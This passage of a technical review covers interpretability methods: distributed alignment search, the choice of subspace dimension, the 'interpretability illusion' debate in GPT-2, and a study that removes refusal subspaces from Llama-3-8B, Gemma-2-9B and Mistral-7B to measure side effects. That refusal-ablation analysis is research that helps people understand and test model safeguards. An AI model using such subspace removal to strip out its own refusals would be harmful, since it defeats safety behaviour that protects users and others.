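where the sum runs over combinations of A and B. Here f is the rest of the network, and CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network assigns a high probability to y*. The columns of V are the k directions. Gradient descent adjusts only V, and the network's own weights stay fixed. The algorithm may contain several variables, in which case each gets its own subspace at right angles to the others.

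The measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of combinations for which the patched network outputs y*.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the role of orientation with a two-neuron network that computes whether two inputs are both true. The network outputs true when its score is positive. The first input enters the layer along the direction (0.94, 0.34), so it is spread across both neurons. In one example, the base has inputs (0, 1) and the source has inputs (1, 1), so replacing the base's first input with the source's should make the output true. With k = 1 in both cases, swapping the first neuron gives a score of −0.26 and the output is false, while swapping the projection onto (0.94, 0.34) gives 0.08 and the output is true.

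For the task with two pairs, they trained three-layer networks and ran DAS at several values of k, the number of dimensions for each variable. They also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as *taxi* in place of *car*, sometimes with a negation. The table gives the IIA.

| Network and layer | Hypothesised variables | Smallest k | Middle k | Largest k |
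|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, layer 1 (k = 1, 2, 8) | L and R | 88% | 97% | 100% |
| | L only | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| | Identity of the first object | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| 16 neurons, layer 2 (k = 1, 2, 8) | L and R | 51% | 54% | 57% |
| BERT, layer 7 (k = 64, 128, 256) | Negation and word relation | 65% | 65% | 67% |
| BERT, layer 9 (k = 64, 128, 256) | Negation and word relation | 96% | 99% | 100% |
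| BERT, layer 11 (k = 64, 128, 256) | Negation and word relation | 91% | 92% | 86% |

The choice of variable and layer matters much more here than k. The hypothesis that the first layer passes on the identity of the first object fails at every k, while L and R reach 88% with only one dimension per variable. The perfect score at k = 8 is weaker evidence than it looks, because two eight-dimensional subspaces fill the whole 16-neuron layer.

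All these figures come from the training data, and each is the best of three runs. This favours large k because a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space has k(d − k) adjustable parameters. In BERT, that is 767 at k = 1, about 45,000 at k = 64 and about 131,000 at k = 256. Geiger and colleagues tested how much a flexible search can achieve on its own by running DAS on untrained networks, which perform at chance (50%). DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

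A perfect IIA can also mislead about what the subspace contains. In BERT, the subspace for the relation between the two words split almost perfectly into one part that encoded the first word and another that encoded the second, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. Later layers could still work out the relation from these two parts. The same test on L gave 51%, so the small network had computed equality and discarded the objects. The smallest subspace in the BERT experiment had 64 dimensions, enough to encode both words. A relation with two possible values could fit in one dimension, so a run at k = 1 might have shown whether BERT stored the relation itself or just the two words.

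### Why results at large k approach a full swap

After a patch, the activation differs from that of the source by

h_B − h′ = (I − VVᵀ)(h_B − h_A).

After a swap inside a k-dimensional subspace, the patched activation still differs from the source activation outside that subspace. If the subspace is random and the activations have d dimensions, the squared length of this remaining difference is on average 1 − k/d times the squared distance between the two original activations. The output therefore approaches that of swapping the whole vector as k grows.

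A trained subspace can match the full swap on its training data with k far smaller than d. With n combinations of base and source, the differences h_B − h_A span at most n dimensions, and a subspace that contains them all reproduces the full swap exactly for every training combination. An analyst who trains on 200 combinations and sets k to 200 can therefore match the full swap without finding anything that generalises, so IIA needs to be measured on new inputs.

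Whether the full swap counts as a success depends on how the analyst chose the inputs. If A and B differ only in the variable under study, replacing the whole vector changes only that variable, so we should expect a high score at k = d wherever the layer carries the variable. If A and B differ in other ways, the full swap changes those too. In the task with two pairs, swapping the entire first layer makes the network answer as it would for B. The prediction for L was that the network would answer as it would for the left pair of B and the right pair of A. These answers agree only when R has the same value in A and B, which happens half the time if equal and unequal pairs are equally common. So the IIA for L, which was 90% at k = 8 and still rising, must fall to about 50% at k = 16.

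The drop from 92% to 86% in layer 11 of BERT might also occur because the subspace includes other variables, although the result would look the same if the search had got stuck in a poor solution.

### Letting the training choose k

DAS requires a separate training run for each k, so a complete sweep for a vector of 1,024 numbers would take 1,024 runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) note in *Interpretability at Scale* that trying only some values of k risks missing real structure. Their version, Boundless DAS, learns k together with the directions.

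An ordinary search by gradient descent cannot adjust k, since k is a whole number and the loss jumps when it changes. Boundless DAS replaces it with a continuous boundary b. It rotates the activation so that the learned directions become coordinates 1 to d, and then swaps only a fraction mᵢ of coordinate i. For a single variable whose subspace starts at the first coordinate, this fraction is approximately

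mᵢ = sigmoid((b − i) / β).

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, so the patch swaps coordinates well below b almost completely and those well above it hardly at all. The temperature β sets how gradual the transition is. With b = 100 and β = 20, the patch replaces 73% of coordinate 80 and 27% of coordinate 120. With β = 2, it replaces more than 99.9% of coordinate 80 and less than 0.1% of coordinate 120. Wu and colleagues lower β step by step during training, then round every fraction to 0 or 1 for evaluation, which leaves an ordinary subspace.

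Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters and activations of 4,096 numbers. The prompt asked whether a price lay between a lower and an upper limit, and Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. They tested four algorithms. The one that checks the price against only the lower limit reached a maximum IIA of 90%, and the one that checks it against both limits reached 86%. An algorithm based on the midpoint between the limits reached 70%, and one that stores the whole interval as a single variable reached 72%.

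As a control, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one, which lowered the IIA for both limits from 83% to 53% at one layer and position. They also ran the search on a model of the same design with random weights. The IIA reached 69% at some positions, but always giving the most frequent answer would have scored 66%. The alignment in the random model failed completely when they changed the prompts, but Alpaca's alignments mostly held when they changed the price limits, added irrelevant text before the question, or replaced yes and no with true and false.

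In successful runs, each variable took up 5% to 10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions, which is a lot for a variable that can only be true or false. The objective as Wu and colleagues state it doesn't penalize wide subspaces, so the learned k may be far larger than the smallest k at which the swap works. They observed that the IIA stayed stable while the boundary shrank during training, which suggests that a broad range of k gives similar results. In unsuccessful runs the boundary shrank to zero, which indicates that the method found no suitable subspace.

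### An ignored direction and a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even a one-dimensional patch can change the output as predicted without locating the variable that the network uses. Success at small k is therefore not enough to show that a patch has found that variable, even though a single direction leaves little room for unrelated content.

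Their construction needs an activation with two coordinates. The first differs between inputs, but the rest of the network ignores it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 on all real inputs. They call such a direction dormant. Suppose the base activation is (−1, 0), the source activation is (1, 0), and the output equals the second coordinate. The output is then 0 for both inputs.

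Now we patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The projection of the base onto v is (−½, −½), which leaves a remainder of (−½, ½). Adding the projection of the source, (½, ½), to this remainder gives (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1.

| Subspace swapped | k | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Ignored axis | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Dormant axis | 1 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
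| Diagonal | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Both axes | 2 | (1, 0) | 0 |

Patching along the diagonal has an effect because the inputs differ along the ignored axis, and the patch turns part of that difference into a change along the dormant axis. Patching either axis alone has no effect. The patched activation (0, 1) never occurs on a real input. Patching in the other direction, from (−1, 0) into (1, 0), gives (0, −1), so the diagonal behaves like a switch with two settings.

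If v makes an angle α with the ignored axis and the inputs differ by Δ along that axis, the patch moves the activation along the dormant axis by

Δ cos α sin α.

The effect is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals half of Δ. A search for the strongest effect should therefore find a direction with roughly equal parts of both directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the decomposition DAS aims for as one subspace per variable, plus an extra subspace for activity that doesn't influence behaviour. In the illusion, half of the learned direction belongs in that extra subspace.

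### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 small, using sentences like "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which should continue with *Mary*. Earlier research had found that a few attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward network of layer 8 lies between these two groups but seemed to contribute very little.

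They trained one direction with DAS inside that feed-forward network and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The base and source sentences differed only in the order of the two names in the opening clause, so a successful patch makes the model prefer the repeated name. The main measure is the percentage fall in the model's preference for the correct name, with preference measured on a logarithmic scale. It is 0% if nothing changes and above 100% if the model on average comes to prefer the wrong name. The tests used names, objects and sentence templates that did not appear in training.

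A matrix maps the feed-forward network's 3,072 activations to the 768 numbers of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on anything that follows. We can therefore split a learned direction exactly into a part that has no effect and a part that can affect later layers.

| What is swapped | k | Fall in preference, feed-forward network | Fall in preference, residual stream |
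|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 1 | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its readable part | 1 | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its ignored part | 1 | 0% | 13.9% |
| Learned subspace | 100 | 62% | 190% |
| The same subspace, split into both parts | 200 | 17% | 200% |
| Whole vector | 3,072 or 768 | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward network, swapping activations along a single direction removed almost half of the model's preference for the correct name, although swapping the entire vector slightly increased it. Removing the ignored part of the direction eliminated most of this effect. The direction's two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture the formula predicts. The single-direction swap changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, but Makelov and colleagues consider the shift in preference large for one component, since several heads normally carry the signal together.

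The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. Every direction there affects some later layer, so the readable part was taken to be the 192 of 768 dimensions that the three main name-copying heads could use. Removing the rest of the direction only slightly weakened the patch's effect. The direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the one to which those heads are most sensitive, and only the heads that signal the position of the repeated name wrote to it differently for the two name orders. This evidence, which comes from outside the patching experiment, distinguishes the two directions most clearly.

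Makelov and colleagues then replaced the feed-forward network's weights with random ones. They trained a subspace on the randomized network's activations and added the resulting change to the original network's output. The effect was even stronger than with the original weights, so it depended on the layer's location and hardly at all on what the layer had learned.

In GPT-2 XL, they found one-dimensional patches that changed facts, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Again the effect vanished when they removed the ignored part, and swapping the whole vector did almost nothing. They also proved that every such patch has an equivalent edit to the layer's weights at that position. This may explain why some methods for editing facts succeed in layers that don't appear to store the fact.

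They expect the illusion in most feed-forward layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. Such a layer receives the signal passed between the components, so some direction in it will distinguish the inputs, even among the ignored dimensions. The layer's output matrix can produce any vector in the residual stream, so some other direction will reproduce the signal. They support both steps with measurements on GPT-2 but demonstrate the complete illusion only for these two tasks.

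### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the definition of an illusion. They argue that it can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations, so the test would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how the subspaces were trained and evaluated, but they credit the examples with advancing the field.

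A small network from the original study shows why the definition is hard to make precise. It turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The obvious reading is that the third number carries the signal, the first is ignored and the second is dormant. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input x′ gives the activation ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x). The output is then x′, the same as if the third number had been replaced with x′.

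But we can describe the same activations with rotated axes, one of which is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activation along this axis is x/√2, and the output multiplies it by √2, so the supposedly illusory direction now carries the whole signal. Along one of the other two axes, the activation varies but doesn't affect the output, and along the other it is always 0. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the equivalent rotation in a language model would have to mix feed-forward activations with the residual stream. They regard these components as meaningful units because they tend to have different functions.

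That seems a fair defence for GPT-2 small, especially given the result with random weights, but it makes the verdict depend on how one divides up the network. The charge about training is harder to judge. In the conference version of the illusion study, which Geiger also co-authored, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) suggest that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. But overfitting to particular names cannot explain the 46.7%, because that figure comes from new names and a new template. Searching inside a feed-forward network was itself a choice of set-up, and both sides could agree that the residual stream is a safer place to look.

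### What a sweep over k can detect

A sweep over small and moderate k would not have exposed the illusion. Between k = 1 and k = 100, the effect grew from 47% to 62% in the feed-forward network and from 141% to 190% in the residual stream. In both cases, it would look as if the variable needed a few more dimensions for full effect.

Extending the sweep to k = d helps in this case because the effect in the feed-forward network falls to −8% there. But the effect may not fall until k is at or very near d. In the two-dimensional construction, the full swap fails because it includes the second diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, which cancels the movement along the dormant axis. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a subspace can contain every direction except this one, and swapping inside it changes the layer's output by the change from the full swap plus the entire illusory change. So the illusion could in principle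 persist in a trained subspace up to k = 3,071 and disappear only at k = 3,072.

Comparing a subspace swap with a swap of the whole activation vector is informative only where the layer as a whole contributes little. In the network with activation (x, 0, x), swapping the whole vector changes the output to x′ because the vector also contains a genuine route from input to output. Swapping along the disputed direction gives the same output, so the comparison can't show whether that direction is part of the genuine route.

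A better way to use k is to add one particular dimension. If the learned direction mixes an ignored part and a readable part, the analyst can swap activations in the plane that contains both. The ignored part adds nothing, so the result must equal that of swapping the readable part alone. In GPT-2 small, going from k = 1 to k = 2 in this way would reduce the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. A real one-dimensional variable should keep its effect when the dimension is added, as the direction in the residual stream approximately did.

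In the residual stream, swapping one learned direction had a stronger effect than swapping the whole vector, and swapping 100 directions had a much stronger effect. The search rewarded larger shifts between the two names without limit, so it could find subspaces that push the model further than any real input would. The result at k = d is therefore a reference point rather than an upper bound, and an effect well above it is suspect. Training the subspace to match the full swap's output would remove the reward for exceeding it.

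### More flexible maps and a common benchmark

DAS restricts the search to rotations followed by a swap of k coordinates. One could instead allow arbitrary invertible maps, in case a network encodes a variable along a curve. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that unrestricted maps can align almost any network with almost any algorithm, which makes a successful alignment uninformative. Nonlinear maps achieved an IIA of over 80% on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks encode variables linearly. As training progressed, simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect IIA, so the complexity of the map needed is also informative.

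The dimension k and the kind of map both limit what the search can do. A nonlinear map with k = 1 may be far more flexible than a rotation with k = 100, so a small k is little evidence that the search was constrained unless the map is linear. Even a linear map can be too flexible, as Geiger and colleagues showed with very wide untrained networks.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025) compares methods on shared tasks. In its tests, DAS was best at locating variables, as expected, since it was the only method there that trains its directions on the hypothesised algorithm. A method that selects individual neurons also did well. Selecting among sparse autoencoder features did worse, and swapping the whole vector did worst, which fits the calculation for L above, where the full swap carries over too much.

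The benchmark handles size differently in its two parts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that in the part on circuits (sets of components that together perform a task), entrants submit circuits of several sizes, and the score is the area under the curve of performance against size. In the part on variables, they submit a map from activations to features and the location where it applies. Each submission fixes the dimension k, so the score applies only to that k. Methods with nonlinear components improved substantially on the earlier scores in this part. Given the results on untrained models, it would be useful to know how well the same maps score on models with random weights.

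### Six dimensions for one character count

In the study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues took their six dimensions from the mean activations for each character count, rather than searching for directions that change the output. They then tested whether swapping the projection onto those dimensions had an effect.

This order gives some protection against the illusion. In the two-dimensional construction, the mean activations for the two inputs are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). All the variance lies along the ignored axis, so PCA selects that axis, and patching it does nothing. PCA does not select the diagonal because it does not use the output and the dormant direction has no variance. However, PCA can miss a direction that matters but varies little, and it requires the analyst to know in advance which variable to average over.

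To compare the character count with a particular line width, a model needs a readout that can respond strongly to a count of 75 and weakly to both 50 and 100. If the model placed all 150 counts along a straight line, one direction would hold them all, but a linear readout could only rise or fall from one end of the line to the other. Giving each count its own direction would solve this, but it would take 150 dimensions instead of six.

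A curve is a compromise. Suppose the counts lie evenly around a circle, so that count c has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ) with θ = 2πc/150. The dot product of two counts is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when they are equal and falls off on both sides. The peak is broad, though, and counts ten apart still have a similarity of 0.91. Adding the coordinates cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ and sin 3θ makes the curve twist through six dimensions. The average similarity at a distance of ten falls to

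(cos 24° + cos 48° + cos 72°) / 3 ≈ 0.63.

The similarity falls to half its maximum at a distance of about 12 counts, compared with 25 on the circle. Only one quantity changes along the curve, but distinguishing its values takes several dimensions, and distinguishing them more sharply takes more dimensions.

The model's actual curve is less regular. Gurnee and colleagues say it resembles a helix in the first three components, with a more complicated twist in the next three. They also trained 150 classifiers, one for each count. These were typically off by about five characters, and each responded mainly to counts near its own and faintly to counts at certain greater distances. The six-dimensional example has similar secondary peaks, which result from fitting many values into few dimensions. Six principal components explained 82% of the variance in the classifiers' weights, compared with 95%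 for the mean activations, so the case for using exactly six dimensions depends on which vectors one analyses.

The curve is also why patching too few dimensions can fail here. If the base is at (1, 0) on the circle and the source is at (0, 1), swapping only the first coordinate gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every count. Swapping both coordinates gives the source's position. A partial swap on a curve produces an activation that matches no count, rather than one partway between the two counts, and the later layers may respond unpredictably.

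Gurnee and colleagues patched the count at the point where the model predicts whether the word *aluminum* will fit on the current line. They changed the count in three adjacent early layers at the last two tokens, adjusting the value at the earlier token so that the two counts were consistent. Swapping activations within the six dimensions was enough to change the line break. This does not show that six is the minimum, which would require testing the same swap at k = 1 to 5.

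They defined their ablation experiment for a general k. In one early layer, they set the projection onto the top k components of the mean activations to zero, and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing a random subspace of the same dimension. This control does not match the amount of variance removed. However, the finding that the damage was concentrated on line breaks does not depend on the control, because the losses for line breaks and for other tokens came from the same ablation with the same k.

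## Side effects of removing a behaviour's subspace

Removing a subspace can change behaviours other than the one it was fitted to. Sharma and colleagues, whose subspaces were the earlier example of chance overlap, measured these side effects for refusal, a model's tendency to decline certain requests. They divided requests into categories, fitted a two-dimensional subspace to each, and tested whether removing one category's subspace also changed refusal decisions in the others. Their method requires two dimensions, and their conclusions depend on both.

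### Contrast vectors and the decision margin

The main dataset has 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful content, copyright, sexual content, deception and policy violations. In each category, 60 requests are used to fit the subspace and 20 to measure effects. The model processes every request twice, once with instructions that favour complying and once with instructions that favour refusing. The contrast vector for a request is the difference between the two activations at the last token.

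Sharma and colleagues subtract the average contrast vector, apply PCA to what remains, and keep the top r components as the category's subspace. The components therefore describe how contrasts differ between requests. PCA would miss a direction along which every contrast shifts by the same amount, because the contrasts have no variance along it.

To measure effects, they give the model a neutral version of the request and compare the probabilities of two fixed labels. The decision margin is

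μ = log P(refuse) − log P(comply).

The effect of a removal is the change in the average margin. The margin uses natural logarithms, so a change of 4.3 multiplies or divides the odds between the labels by about 74. The margin measures a preference between two words, and is weaker evidence about the longer answers a model would write.

The selectivity ratio is the average size of the effect that removing a subspace has on its own category, divided by the average size of the effect on the other categories. A ratio well above 1 means the removal mostly affects its target category, and a ratio below 1 means it affects the other categories more.

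### A second subspace for the decision

All five categories involve the same choice between refusing and complying, which could make their subspaces look alike. Sharma and colleagues therefore pool the contrast vectors from all categories, apply PCA, and rank the components by how strongly they correlate with the margin. They take the top k_dec components as the decision subspace, remove it from the contrast vectors, and refit each category's subspace with r dimensions as before.

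The study uses the refitted subspaces only to compute overlaps. For the removal experiments, it uses the original subspaces, which may still contain decision directions. So r affects both overlaps and side effects, while k_dec affects only overlaps.

An invented example shows how the two dimensions interact. Suppose the contrasts in categories A and B vary most along two decision directions, which both categories share. In order of decreasing variance, the third direction is specific to each category, the fourth is shared, and the fifth is again specific to each category. The table gives the overlap between the subspaces for A and B.

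| | k_dec = 0 | k_dec = 1 | k_dec = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r = 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| r = 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The same two categories look identical or unrelated depending on the choice of r and k_dec. Going from r = 1 to r = 2 lowers the overlap if k_dec is 1 and raises it if k_dec is 2. At r = 2 and k_dec = 2, the values Sharma and colleagues chose, the overlap describes directions that the removal would not affect, because the original two-dimensional subspace is spanned by the two decision directions.

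The real subspaces are less extreme. At the eighth layer from the output of Llama-3-8B, the original subspace for each of the five categories has one direction 6 to 10 degrees from the decision subspace and another at least 80 degrees from it. Removing any of these subspaces therefore removes much the same decision direction, and this overlap alone would make a selective effect unlikely. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the smaller angle ranges from 35 to 80 degrees.

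Removing decision directions before computing overlaps is also best supported in Llama-3-8B, where it lowered the overlap between categories from 0.83 to 0.67, averaged over the last twelve layers. In the other two models, the average overlap rose slightly, from 0.25 to 0.27 and from 0.30 to 0.33, so shared decision directions don't seem to have inflated it there.

### The sweep over r

Sharma and colleagues varied r at the eighth layer from the output of Gemma-2-9B.

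| r | Effect on the target category | Effect on other categories | Selectivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

The removal looks fairly selective at r = 1 and still counts as selective at r = 2, but at r = 3 it affects other categories more than its target. The third dimension increases the side effects by a third without adding to the effect on the target.

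Sharma and colleagues chose r = 2 as a compromise. They argue that one dimension is too few to isolate what is specific to a category, since the effect on the target is weak and the subspaces overlap heavily. They suggest that a three-dimensional subspace includes variation that the categories share. They also report that the leading eigenvalues are not well separated, which makes a single direction unstable. That is a good reason to avoid r = 1, but r = 2 is stable only if the second and third eigenvalues are clearly separated.

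The compromise also affects Sharma and colleagues' main conclusion, that behaviours are hard to modify independently. The ratio was highest at r = 1, the dimension they rejected. Had they used it, they could have reported a weak but moderately selective intervention.

In another experiment from the same study, however, removing the smaller subspace was much less selective. The experiment varied the strength of removal for deception and sexual content. At full strength in Gemma-2-9B, removing one dimension changed the target's margin by 0.14 and the most affected other category's by 0.90, while removing two changed them by 3.26 and 3.33. Weakening the removal reduced both effects but didn't make it selective. The full-strength effects are smaller than those the study reports elsewhere for the same categories and layer, so the set-up may have differed.

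*SCALPEL* (2026) also favours two dimensions. It disables language model capabilities by training small changes to the weights, and compares different ranks for these changes on five tasks. Rank 1 removed capabilities most strongly on some tasks but was inconsistent, while rank 2 worked on all five. This only weakly supports r = 2 in the refusal study, because the rank of a weight change differs from the number of directions removed from an activation.

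### How much three values can support

At r = 2, the published ratios range from 0.91 to 1.23 across six layers in each of three models, which gives some idea of how much the ratio varies for reasons other than dimension. The values at r = 1 and r = 3 both fall outside this range, so the dimension probably matters. But the drop from 1.13 to 0.82 is only about as large as the range at r = 2, and the study gives no confidence intervals for the drop.

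The ratio also depends on how we define a side effect. At r = 2, it falls from about 1.1 to 0.98 if we use the largest effect on any one of the other four categories instead of their average. An analyst could therefore call the same removal slightly selective or slightly unselective. Two of the five subspaces also account for three quarters of the total effect on the target categories, so the average across subspaces depends heavily on those two.

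In the sweep of one layer of Gemma-2-9B with these prompts, side effects grew faster than the intended effect as r rose from 1 to 3. The sweep cannot show whether r = 2 is best in the other models, or whether the ratio of intended effect to side effects would keep falling at r = 5 or r = 10.

### Nearly the same shift in every category

The individual effects at r = 2 help explain why the ratio is close to 1. In the same layer of Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for policy violations changed the margin by 6.7 to 8.7 in every category, while removing the subspace for harmful content changed it by only 0.2 to 0.5. Even for requests about harmful content, removing any of the other four subspaces changed the margin more than removing the harmful content subspace did.

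The choice of which subspace to remove accounts for 99% of the variance among the 25 effects in Gemma-2-9B, and for even more in Mistral-7B. In Llama-3-8B it accounts for 31%, and the category tested accounts for another 60%. The particular combination of subspace and category therefore matters little in all three models. Removing a subspace mostly shifts the model's general preference between the two labels, and such a shift gives a selectivity ratio near 1.

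Sharma and colleagues ablate to zero, which could produce such a shift because it also deletes the average component that all prompts share. If later layers respond roughly linearly, deleting this component moves all the margins by the same amount. Repeating the sweep with ablation to the mean would show how much of the side effect comes from deleting the average. But a shared shift cannot explain the whole sweep, because it pushes the ratio towards 1, and the ratio is below 1 at r = 3.

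Adding directions also causes side effects with a common pattern. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, added one direction at a time to the activations of three models and scored 67 behaviours. A single pattern, from elaborate to terse answers, explained about 64% of the variance among the effects. After correcting for the number of tests, they found significant side effects in 33% to 50% of the pairs of direction and behaviour. They used only one direction per behaviour, so even k = 1 does not guarantee a selective intervention.

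### The sweep over k_dec

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether subspaces that overlap more have larger effects on each other's categories. They varied k_dec from 1 to 4 in three models, with r fixed at 2.

| Model | Quantity | k_dec = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Mean overlap | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| | Correlation with side effects | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
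| Gemma-2-9B | Mean overlap | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| | Correlation with side effects | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | Mean overlap | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| | Correlation with side effects | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.06 | −0.04 |

The correlation in Llama-3-8B falls from 0.54 to 0.02 as k_dec changes, although the reported mean overlap moves by at most 0.08. The side effects are identical in every column, so the change must come from the overlaps of individual pairs. Some rose and others fell, so the mean changed little. An analyst who checked only the mean overlap would have concluded that k_dec hardly matters.

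Sharma and colleagues say that the correlation in some cases reverses sign at k_dec of 3 or more. The only negative value is the −0.04 in Mistral-7B. It comes from 240 pairs, since each of twelve layers has five removed subspaces with four other categories each. With 240 independent pairs, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about

1 / √(240 − 3) ≈ 0.065,

which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.09. The value is thus easily compatible with zero, or with a weak positive correlation, and the sign reversal is not established.

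By the same calculation, any correlation between −0.13 and 0.13 is indistinguishable from zero. In Gemma-2-9B, only the correlation of 0.16 at k_dec = 2 falls outside this range, so a study that used any of the other three values of k_dec would have found no clear relationship in that model.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the 240 pairs are not independent. Overlap is symmetric, so each value occurs twice, and neighbouring layers have similar activations. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, removing one subspace also has nearly the same effect on all four other categories. If we count only the 60 combinations of layer and removed subspace, the limit rises to about 0.25, and only the first three values for Llama-3-8B are above it.

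The decline in Llama-3-8B is much better supported than the reversal in Mistral-7B. If we treat the correlations at k_dec = 1 and 4 as independent, with 60 pairs each, the drop is about three standard errors in Llama-3-8B and about 1.5 in Mistral-7B. Gemma-2-9B has no clear trend.

### Reasons for the falling correlation

Sharma and colleagues attribute the decline to removing too many components. They think the first two decision components carry nearly all the variation related to the margin, so removing a third or fourth takes away useful structure. The later components may also be partly arbitrary. Pooling 60 requests from each of five categories gives about 300 contrast vectors and nearly as many components. Among that many, the strongest chance correlation with the margin would be around 0.18.

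The decline could also mean that overlap predicted side effects only because the subspaces still contained some decision content, and that structure specific to the categories contributed little. Removing more of the decision content would then eliminate the correlation. To separate these explanations, one could remove two decision components and then one or two unrelated components with similar variance. If the correlation still fell, the cause would be the loss of structure in general.

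One reason given for k_dec = 2 is that it yields a strong correlation between overlap and effects. Choosing a dimension partly by the result it produces makes the result less convincing. However, k_dec = 1 gives a higher correlation in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, so the choice did not maximise the correlation in every model.

A more basic limitation of overlap as a predictor is that it is the same in both directions, while side effects are not. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the policy subspace changed the margin for harmful content by 6.71, while removing the harmful-content subspace changed the policy margin by 0.21. Ong and colleagues found that the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant. No symmetric measure can predict both effects in such a pair, and the best one they tried explained 23% of the variance on held-out behaviours. Squaring Sharma and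 colleagues' correlations at k_dec = 2 gives about 18% of the variance explained in Llama-3-8B and under 5% in the other models.

A second proposed factor is the angle between a category's subspace and the decision subspace, with smaller angles accompanying larger effects. This pattern holds poorly in the Gemma-2-9B layer used for the r sweep. The deception subspace there is nearly perpendicular to the decision subspace, at 75 degrees, but removing the deception subspace has the second-largest effects. The angle also depends on k_dec, because enlarging the decision subspace can reduce it but cannot increase it.

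### What the random control rules out

As a control, Sharma and colleagues removed 15 random two-dimensional subspaces at each of the last twelve layers. This changed the margin by an average of 0.013 to 0.025, depending on the model. Removing the fitted subspaces changed their own category's margin by 3.1 to 5.0, or 147 to 319 times as much. The ratio varied widely between layers, from 11 to 366 in Mistral-7B, but the fitted subspaces always had the larger effect.

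This rules out the possibility that removing just any two dimensions would change the decision by a similar amount. It doesn't rule out that removing two high-variance directions would do so, because the control was not matched for variance. Nadaf acknowledges this limitation in a similar control, which matched the dimension, the layers and the operation but not the share of the activation removed.

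A stricter comparison can shrink the advantage. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) added a direction intended to reduce sycophancy to the activations of Qwen3-14B, and scaled every control direction until it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The intended direction had an effect of 4.23, compared with a 95th percentile of 2.35 for random directions and 3.84 for random directions within the top eight principal components. It still exceeded all 320 controls of each kind, but by a much smaller factor than the hundreds in the refusal study. The two experiments differ in model, behaviour and operation, so the contrast shows only how much a control can matter.

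Matching the amount removed does not guarantee a fair comparison either. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) warns that a removal can have a strong effect even if it barely shortens the activation. It compared each removal with the removal of a random subspace of the same dimension, and in 6 of 42 cases the random removal did as much damage.

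The control in the refusal study covers only r = 2, so it provides no baseline for the rise in side effects at r = 3. It also can't show whether a subspace is specific to its category. A better control for that would fit subspaces to requests mixed from all five categories. If removing those subspaces had the same effects, the effects would not depend on fitting each subspace to a single category.

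### What the bootstrap rules out

The stability figures quoted earlier come from a bootstrap that refits the subspaces on resampled requests. The table lists them next to the overlaps between different categories at the same layer.

| Model | Same category, resampled | Different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The comparison with chance rules out that the subspaces are just noise, but it doesn't test whether different categories have different subspaces. In Mistral-7B, a category's subspace is hardly more similar to a refitted version of itself than to another category's subspace, and three of the ten pairs of categories overlap by more than 0.33. The bootstrap therefore gives little evidence that the five subspaces in this model differ, although 60 requests per category may be too few to reveal the differences.

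The low stability in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B also makes the overlaps between categories less reliable, which could weaken their correlation with side effects.

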